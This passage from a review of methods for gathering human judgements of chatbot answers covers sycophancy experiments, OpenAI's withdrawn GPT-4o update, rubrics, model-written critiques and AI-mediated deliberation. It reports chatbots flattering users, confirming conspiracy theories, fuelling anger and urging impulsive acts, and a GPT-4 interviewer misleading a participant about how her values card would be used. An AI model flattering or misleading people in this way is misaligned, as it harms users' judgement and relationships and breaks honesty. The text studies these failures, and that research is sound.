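*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the asker to be at fault. Participants read either a reply that took the asker's side or one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own.

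The table shows how answers on seven-point scales differed after sycophantic advice:

| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---:|---:|
| How right they thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on these ratings would make it more sycophantic, and its users would probably apologise less.

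"Probably" is needed because Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the advice, and didn't check later whether anyone had apologised or ask participants to rate the advice again. In the real quarrels, nobody had heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

The results of the first experiment also depend on the comparison reply, which told the asker that she was wrong, so they combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used as the comparison a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These aren't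 the same measures as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that some of the earlier effect may have come from the critical reply.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people tire of flattery and rate it lower as they get more of it. For three weeks, they studied 1,364 people randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers picked topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that agreement could do harm.

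Throughout the study, participants with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, felt better afterwards, and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense that the chatbot understood them also grew faster over the three weeks than the neutral group's did, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. The neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

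The 0.19-point difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replication. But if the effect is real, a hindsight rating would miss this kind of harm. A buyer can see that her television lacks 8K and knows who told her otherwise, but someone who enjoys her friends' company slightly less has no reason to connect this with a chatbot. The researchers could detect the connection only by comparing groups. To get her considered judgement of the chatbot, they would have to tell her the result and then ask whether she wanted to keep using the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether such warnings change people's preferences.

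Real conversations show a similar difference between harms that people notice and harms they don't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

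In a group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many came back upset that they had sent them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, users had accepted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and some had lost money or damaged relationships by acting on them. Most users in this second group still held those beliefs and didn't recognise the outcome as bad, so they might well have given another thumbs-up if asked for a second rating.

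This evidence is observational, and people who click thumbs up or down may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues could also detect regret only when a user returned to the same conversation to express it, so they can't say how often people regretted such advice without telling the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI missed this problem in its April 2025 update, which it later withdrew, even though it had both ratings and expert testers available. It published its first explanation on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

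The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had found the thumbs data useful in the past, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people also give it to answers that agree with them.

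Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test against the old version, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial therefore relied on much the same feedback as the new reward signal, and was unlikely to expose a fault that people enjoy at first.

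Experienced staff at OpenAI also spend a long time talking to each new model. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't test for it. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good test results and satisfied users and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

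The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The episode is evidence that a favourable trial based on first reactions can miss a serious fault, and that experienced testers may sense a fault without being able to name it. It is weaker evidence that users changed their minds after a weekend with the flattering model, because OpenAI's two statements include no ratings from the same people before and after, and those who complained may never have liked the model.

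OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its A/B tests. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. The company also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a similar choice by having 500 people talk briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and pick one to continue with. Participants picked the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Given a menu of personalities, many users would probably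 pick the flattering one, though perhaps fewer would if it were labeled as flattering.

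## Criteria, written reasons and critiques for individual raters

Outcomes can take weeks to arrive, and people may never notice some harms, so researchers have also tried to improve the judgements raters make while reading a response. They give the rater a list of criteria, ask her to write down her reasons, or show her a critique or some evidence. Criteria and reasons are meant to keep her from judging on general impression alone, while critiques and evidence may supply something she missed.

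### Scoring one criterion at a time

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a rater uses one by one to score a response. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test from Scale AI, contains 1,100 questions about law and finance, each with its own rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Professionals in those fields wrote the questions and the rubrics. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of a response, and has a weight between −10 and 10. An essential point earns 8 to 10 and an optional extra earns 1 to 3, while a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code, loses points. The grader decides only which criteria the response meets.

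This should reduce the influence of general impressions, which seemed to affect Hosking's raters. Raters are harder to sway when they check whether a response gives the right filing deadline than when they score its accuracy out of five.

Graders still disagree. When two experts graded responses to 101 PRBench questions, their agreement was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. o4-mini, the language model Akyürek and colleagues chose as their grader, agreed with the experts about equally well (0.60). Independent experts had earlier accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, so people can agree on a criterion and still disagree about whether a response meets it.

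A rater's general impression can also affect their scores on separate criteria. *SurveyLens* (2026) had experts compare long research surveys on their outline, content and references separately. They picked the same winner for outline and content 69.4% of the time, and the paper suggests that headings partly influenced their view of the content. But a well-organised survey may also have better content.

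### How weights decide the winner

Suppose the television shopper asks for a comparison of three sets and gets two answers, neither of which contains a false statement. A grader applies this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives each set's resolution correctly | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives the length of each warranty | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Compares energy use | +3 | 0 | 3 |
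| Recommends a set in the first two sentences | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Includes details she didn't ask for | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **13** |

The shopper votes for A because it tells her straight away which set to buy, but B wins on the rubric. If the rubric's author had given an early recommendation a weight of 6 instead of 3, A would have won by 14 to 13. On PRBench's scale, that would change the criterion from "slightly important" to "important", and two sensible people could easily disagree about which label fits.

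The totals don't show whether she voted hastily and overlooked warranties she would be glad of later, or whether the rubric's author just cares more about warranties than she does.

Weights often matter less than this example suggests. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a rubric for search results on 2,000 pairs that people had already judged. A language model using the rubric matched their judgments 79.3% of the time, and 79.0% when all criteria were weighted equally. A set of results that is better on nearly every criterion scores higher under almost any weights. Weights matter when each option is better on different criteria, as with the shopper's two answers.

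### Lawyers who used both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with pairwise choices from the same pool of 51 lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in qualities such as precision and depth. The lawyers alternated between tasks where they scored three responses with an expert-written rubric and tasks where they chose between the responses in pairs.

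In pairwise choices, the lawyers picked the response with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 4.7 minutes to score a response and 1.9 minutes to make a choice. The rubrics may have measured the wrong things, since the two responses earned the same points in about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons.

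However, the better responses were also longer. Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker responses that were longer than the better ones, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in pairwise choices. Removing that share of the advantage from the overall figure of 66.9% would leave about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. The comparison is rough, because length may have helped the rubric scores too. The estimate also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since a legal document that deals with unusual cases has to be longer.

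Other evaluations of rubrics use people's verdicts as the standard. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts agreed with each other on 84% of preferences, and a model judge fell 12.7 percentage points short of that. Giving the judge a rubric reduced the gap to 9.6 points. In *From Relevance to Utility*, agreement was only 68.7% without a rubric. Rubrics therefore seem to help models predict people's verdicts, though clearer wording may not add much. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying model judges' rubrics produced no detectable gain in their agreement with human ratings.

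Agreement with people's votes is a poor test of whether a rubric corrects hasty judgements. If people vote for a false answer because it sounds confident, a rubric that penalises the error will agree with them less. Researchers would need to compare the rubric's scores with verdicts people reached after checking the answers, or with known errors.

### Asking for reasons

A rater who has to explain her choice may notice that she has no good reason for it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first scored two responses on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They then said which was better and by how much, and explained their choice in writing. They couldn't call the responses equally good, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences.

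Agreement on these preferences rose from 0.49 to 0.88 in the final dataset because Wang and colleagues discarded data. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then removed pairs on which even those three differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Like other consistency filters, this may also remove cases where people have different tastes.

Neither figure compares annotators who gave reasons with those who didn't, so neither shows whether writing reasons improved judgement. The order may also matter, because an annotator who has to choose and justify can easily choose first and then write a defence. Most of Wu's participants explained choices they had never made. Writing the reasons first might avoid this, but in the jam experiment it made people's ratings worse by the experts' standard.

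A developer could still use the reasons to learn what a preference was about. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched its annotators' justifications for keywords and linked about half of the justifications to correctness and 31% to length. As in PRISM, though, the reasons people give don't necessarily show what influenced them. The project also limited justifications to one or two sentences, and they averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in the earlier dataset.

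The written reasons did not help in training either. Wang and colleagues trained a model to pick the better response, and it scored 90.0 out of 100 on a standard test when trained on the choices alone and 88.1 when trained on the full justifications. They caution that their dataset was small and that more structured explanations might work better.

A direct test would randomly assign raters to give reasons before choosing, after choosing or not at all. If the experimenter planted errors in some responses, they could see which group approved the fewest flawed responses.

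### Critiques written by a model

Critiques are meant to help raters catch errors they would otherwise miss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people were asked to find faults in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a language model. Neither group had a time limit, and the critiques made little difference to how long people took.

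Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to find. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time. The same writers also judged whether the other criticisms were valid:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
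| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The share of false alarms hardly changed, but their number rose along with the number of real faults people found. People also rated more harshly with critiques, giving the model's own summaries an average of 4.9 out of seven, compared with 5.6 when working alone. The planted flaws suggest that some of this harshness was justified, though invalid criticisms could also have lowered the ratings.

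In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in computer code, partly by having contractors hide bugs in working answers. It caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors took about 50 minutes per critique and could run the code. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than they did. Contractors who started from its critiques and edited them wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. They also made more false or trivial complaints than contractors working alone, though fewer than CriticGPT.

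The team also ran CriticGPT, without the search step that usually selects its best critiques, on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

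The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers. The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these were presumably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have believed a false critique. A fairer test would have people review the same flagged answers with and without the critique, and have someone check which verdicts were right.

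### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant that gives raters its own verdict can make them less accurate when that verdict is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters recruited through Prolific judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict.

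The main experiment used 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It got only 60.5% of them right, fewer than people did without help. Ten separate groups of raters saw different parts of its work, or none of it.

Search results and quotations worked best. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, 79.3% of these raters' judgements were correct, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, 64.0% were correct with help and 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

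Other raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict. They were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing raters two opposing arguments, like a short debate, avoided the losses but didn't improve accuracy.

A quotation probably helps because the rater still has to decide whether it supports the sentence. If the television shopper saw the relevant line of the manufacturer's specification sheet, she could settle the 8K question herself instead of having to decide whether to trust the assistant's verdict of "accurate".

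### More practice, time and information

Jain and colleagues later repeated the task with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. Across the full set of 1,918 sentences, unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer gave a detectable benefit on the difficult sentences, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, now lowered accuracy. A developer who tests an assistant only on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has started to make their judgments less accurate.

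Raters may have become more accurate because they had learned the task, because they took longer, or both. They spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence in the first round and an average of 4.6 minutes in the later round, although the later average includes raters who had an assistant's output to read. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different amounts of time, so they can't separate the effect of practice from that of extra time.

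*JudgmentBench* does not show what expertise adds, because all of its raters were lawyers. Pairwise choices beat rubrics at every level of experience, but the margin was smallest among the most senior lawyers. An experiment on expertise would give specialists and non-specialists the same time, sources and responses, preferably including some responses with known errors.

Missing information can make even experts disagree. HealthBench, like PRBench, uses rubrics, in its case to test AI answers to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of disagreement between physicians were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but longer thought can't make up for it.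 If a question doesn't say whether the patient is pregnant, a physician can't work it out by thinking longer.

### What each judgement costs

More careful methods tend to cost more, but pay rates vary so much that they can affect the cost more than the method does. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid crowd workers one cent per comparison. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they recruited them, although some worked for free.

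| Judgement | Typical time | Approximate cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crowd worker chooses between two answers | – | $0.01 |
| Lawyer chooses between two responses | 1.9 minutes | $4 or $32 |
| Lawyer scores one response with a rubric | 4.7 minutes | $10 or $79 |
| Rater checks one sentence without help | 2.4 minutes | – |
| Contractor writes a critique of some code | 50 minutes | – |

The rubric figures leave out the work of writing the rubric, which can be considerable. PRBench has about 18 criteria per question. But once a rubric exists, a language model can apply it to any number of responses. *ProfBench* (2025), which has experts write criteria for tasks in science and business, reports that running its whole test with a model as grader costs $12. This is a strong reason for developers to prefer rubrics, even if a lawyer using one is slower and no more accurate than a lawyer who simply chooses.

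### Taste, correctness and the author's criteria

Critiques and fact-checking mainly help raters judge correctness. The shopper can learn from a quoted specification sheet that a set lacks 8K, but not whether she would rather read about it in a list or a paragraph. Critiques can also indirectly affect raters' preferences about length. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, most of the model's critiques were about omissions from a summary. A rater who sees mainly such critiques may start to favour longer answers, whether or not she wants the extra detail.

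Written reasons and rubrics can deal with style directly. A rater can write that an answer was too long for her, and that is useful to know even if she is a poor judge of its accuracy. A rubric can set a limit of 200 words, but its writer has to choose the number. If a rater prefers a 400-word answer but marks it down as instructed, her score reflects the rubric writer's taste.

Sometimes the instructions explicitly tell raters to apply a given criterion instead of their own preference. The crowd workers who earned one cent per comparison had to choose the answer that best fitted a given balance of helpfulness and verbosity. Their choices can show whether a model follows that balance, but not whether the workers liked its answers.

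The choice of rubric can greatly change a rater's verdicts. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose between responses in 100 pairs, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics written by Gemini. They were 92% accurate with the human-written rubrics and 61% accurate with Gemini's. The experiment had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether either kind improved on their unaided judgement.

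People may not accept criteria that another person wrote. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts compared rubrics for questions they had selected. A rubric that combined points from several reports won 70% of its comparisons, while rubrics written by people won 28%. An individual author may have missed points that the reports covered, but a more complete rubric isn't necessarily closer to what a particular reader wants.

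A developer could let each rater set her own weights. The shopper could then give an early recommendation a 6, and her rubric would match her vote. But those weights would be stated priorities, and she might set them as quickly as PRISM's participants moved their sliders. A better design would show her both answers, point out where her vote and rubric differ, and let her change either one.

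## Deliberation and interviews about values

Experts can't write an answer key for how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who says she is considering an abortion, as they could for a factual question such as whether a television has 8K. Some raters will have firm and opposing views about what she should hear, while others may have no view and give an answer only because someone asked (a non-attitude).

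Researchers have therefore tried having people discuss such answers with each other, or interviewing them about what matters to them and why. They hope to get more considered views than a quick vote provides. But these procedures also give whoever runs them more chances to influence the result.

### Discussing a chatbot's answers in a group

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, recruited 44 people from four groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. They met online in eight small groups. The process had four steps:

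1. Each participant rated six to nine short chatbot conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and gave reasons.
2. The group discussed these conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator.
3. After discussing each conversation, participants rated it again without seeing each other's ratings.
4. Two of the researchers turned participants' comments into rules for a chatbot, and outside experts checked that the rules matched the comments.

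The researchers chose conversations that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly offensive. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot replies that someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that this could discourage the user from applying. Another wanted the chatbot to say that it couldn't tell and suggest a better source of help.

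The discussions led to 38 rules. Participants wanted sources for factual claims, and nearly all the communities wanted the chatbot to avoid sounding too certain about complex social and political topics. Hosking's raters preferred assertive responses to cautious ones, though many of the cautious ones were refusals. STELA's participants also wanted more context on complex issues, so longer answers were of some use to them.

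Bergman and colleagues compared STELA's rules with those that developers had written for three chatbots. Impartiality accounted for about 21% of STELA's rules and at most 4% of any developer's. Discussion may not explain the difference, since the participants were also different people from the developers and were looking at conversations about identity and prejudice.

STELA's ratings from before and after discussion could show whether people changed their minds about the same responses, but the paper's main text draws on the transcripts and doesn't compare the two sets of ratings. A comparison would also need a group that rated the responses twice without discussing them.

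### An AI mediator

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compared people's positions before and after deliberation. They used language models to build a mediator that writes statements people with different opinions might all endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, typically in groups of five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 rather than chatbot responses.

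For each question, participants privately write their opinions. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. Participants rank the most promising drafts and privately criticise the winner. The mediator uses their criticisms to write new versions, which participants rank again. Finally, participants choose between the original winner and the best revision.

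In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time, possibly just because it came later and they had put work into it. To test this, the team had another 245 people write critiques, then showed them revisions from a mediator that had received the critiques and from one that hadn't. These participants ranked the revisions based on critiques higher, even after the team controlled for length, so order and effort can't fully explain the preference.

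The AI also did slightly better than human mediators. In each of 75 groups, a randomly chosen member received training and was promised a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the human ones 105, and longer statements got higher ratings. But participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly when the team controlled for length.

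To measure how divided a group was, Tessler and colleagues calculated

$$G = |p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{disagree}}|$$

where the two terms are the shares of the group that agree and disagree with a position. If three people agree and two disagree, $G$ is 20 percentage points. If one of the two changes sides, it rises to 60.

Groups were less divided after AI mediation. Groups whose members exchanged opinions without a mediator did not converge, so answering the same question twice can't explain the change.

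However, $G$ rises by the same amount whether someone is persuaded by a good argument or gives in to the majority, and support for the majority position did grow. Tessler and colleagues reply that the revised statements visibly incorporated the minority's criticisms. Participants also wrote and ranked in private, which should reduce the pressure to conform, although a group statement can still show someone that she is in the minority.

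Another concern is that the team trained the mediator to maximise people's approval of its statements. As the shopper's chatbot shows, people may approve of a statement on first reading because it misleads them. Broad endorsement is therefore good evidence that people can accept the compromise, but weaker evidence that they have thought the question through.

### Which of two values is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find the values behind people's opinions. Their project was one of ten in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which Ganguly and Moats (2024) reviewed in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*. The 500 participants were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions addressed to a chatbot, about an abortion, a boy who won't do his homework,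 or the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021.

GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about choices she had made and what she had paid attention to when making them. It summarised her answers on a "values card", which she could correct. She then read three stories GPT-4 had written about people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and said whether each person had become wiser.

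A new value counted as "wiser" if it clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with something else that matters. For example, a parent who values discipline might realise that he really wants his son to feel a sense of achievement, and that sparking the boy's curiosity is a better way to give him that.

The researchers linked two values when most participants who judged the change from one to the other agreed that it was a gain in wisdom. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links, with each link applying to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along the links. If people consider value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, some of B's support also counts towards C.

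"Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion. It rose to the top of this ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though it is only one example.

A participant only has to judge whether someone in a story has learned something, whereas the full-information accounts require imagining a person who knows everything. But her verdict may depend on how well GPT-4 tells the story, and the researchers had instructed it to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally good story about a parent who starts out valuing curiosity and comes to value discipline. If people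 approved both changes, their votes would be weak evidence of which value is wiser.

The interviewer can also influence the result. One participant began by calling abortion murder, and GPT-4 produced a card under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist do this would violate her own faith. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, because the project was collecting values for a shared model. She accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the published transcript ends without a revised card.

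Participants liked the process. When the researchers showed them where their value had ended up, 89% considered its position fair. An appendix describes the same figure as the share who endorsed the winning value over their own, which is a stronger claim, because someone can accept that her value lost fairly and still think it was better.

### Working out a standard before scoring

The procedure in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law, produces a separate standard for each person. In the main study, 21 people decided what counts as "respectful" behaviour for a simulated agent that picks apples in a grid of four orchards, three of which belong to others. Some participants cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others also considered, for example, whether it collected rubbish before picking apples.

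Each participant commented on a few examples. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features she was using and suggested others, and she explained why each did or didn't matter to her. If this changed her mind, she could go back and revise her comments, as seven of the 21 did. Next, the system asked her about the case it was least sure of, meaning the one with the highest value of

$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

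where the two terms are the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to each verdict. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, $U$ is 0.9, and with 0.95 and 0.05 it is only 0.1. GPT-3.5 then used the whole conversation to judge new cases on the participant's behalf.

Its verdicts matched the participant's with a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would score 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. But a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's verdicts reached 79% on those dilemmas, so collecting more examples can work better than discussing a few.

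Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. It may, but participants judged all the test cases after the dialogue, and five of the 21 had reconsidered their idea of respect because of the system's suggestions. If a participant adopts a feature GPT-3.5 suggested, GPT-3.5 will predict her later verdicts better whether or not the new standard suits her. The version with the dialogue also had more of her own words to work from than the version without it. Having participants judge some cases before the dialogue and others a week later would show how much the dialogue changed their standards and whether the change lasted.

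*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites findings from other fields that reflection can make doctors' diagnoses more accurate and help consumers report their preferences more accurately. Unlike a diagnosis, however, a judgment about what is "respectful" has no right answer.

### Criteria from a thousand people

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI collected written criteria without any discussion. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. They ranked four responses to each prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After removing unclear and irrelevant entries, the team had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

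Some of these criteria contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both, but a shorter version, which has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, includes neither. The team acknowledges that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

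In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the response that better met the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The criteria also matched the crowd's average ranking on about three quarters of pairs. They therefore reflect people's preferences to some extent, but this agreement doesn't show that they are more considered than the rankings. Participants had ranked the responses before rating or writing any criteria, so some may have been justifying choices they had already made. The ready-made criteria may also have influenced what they wrote.

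In the follow-up, 685 of the original participants ranked three responses to each prompt. Only one of the three came from the original four, so this wasn't a retest. Hitzig and colleagues could have shown participants the original set again to see whether their rankings had changed.

The criteria can also reward length. The team notes that meeting every criterion in the full version could require an overly long answer. A developer who trained a model on the scores might get wordy responses that work through a checklist. Each participant may want only one or two extra points, but an answer that includes all of them could be longer than any participant would like.

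### Later views, other mediators and input order

A considered judgement should outlast the conversation that produced it. Tessler's team measured positions immediately before and after each session, so their results can't show whether the new positions lasted. Participants' approval of the moral graph may also be a first reaction to the procedure. A stronger test would be to ask people again a month later and compare their answers with those of a group that had only voted.

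The order in which a model reads people's contributions can also affect what it writes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that language models' summaries were sensitive to this order and underrepresented minority views. Tessler's mediator was trained for its task and may do better. Outside judges found no detectable difference between its statements and the human ones in fairness or in whether they included the minority view. Researchers could easily check for order effects by shuffling the same opinions and running the mediator again.

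The same AI can also affect groups differently. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails* (2025) reports that one-to-one conversations with a chatbot increased empathy among US participants but not among Latin American ones, and links the difference to how well the model represents each culture. In Tessler's virtual citizens' assembly, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues. The team tested whether biases in the mediator explained these shifts and concluded that they didn't.

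*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. That side is limited in the Habermas Machine because participants write to a mediator and don't talk to each other. But people may be able to learn from one another without meeting. In the moral graph study, 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for them.

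### Who takes part and what it costs

People who volunteer to discuss politics or be interviewed may be unusually willing to reconsider their views. Tessler's team replicated their main findings with a demographically representative sample of UK residents, but a sample that matches the population in age and region could still be unusually open-minded. Klingefjord's team found that participants who began with slogans were just as satisfied as others that their values expressed what they cared about. All of Blair's participants came from one university.

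All of these procedures take much longer than a vote:

| Procedure | Time per participant | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| STELA | 2 hours | 38 rules |
| AI mediator | about 15 minutes per question | One statement per group |
| Moral graph | 15 minutes (median) | 85 values and 100 links |
| Reflective dialogue | 16 to 18 minutes (average) | One person's standard |

STELA paid each participant $150, or about $6,600 in all, not including the cost of the moderator and experts. A developer could hardly hold a discussion about every pair of responses, but could use a few discussions to write rules for ordinary raters to apply.

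Bergman and colleagues caution that raters may find such rules hard to interpret. Under one rule, a chatbot should give several perspectives on political issues but make clear when the facts strongly favour one side. A rater with two minutes and no sources would have to guess how strong the evidence is, and might base that guess on how confident the response sounds.
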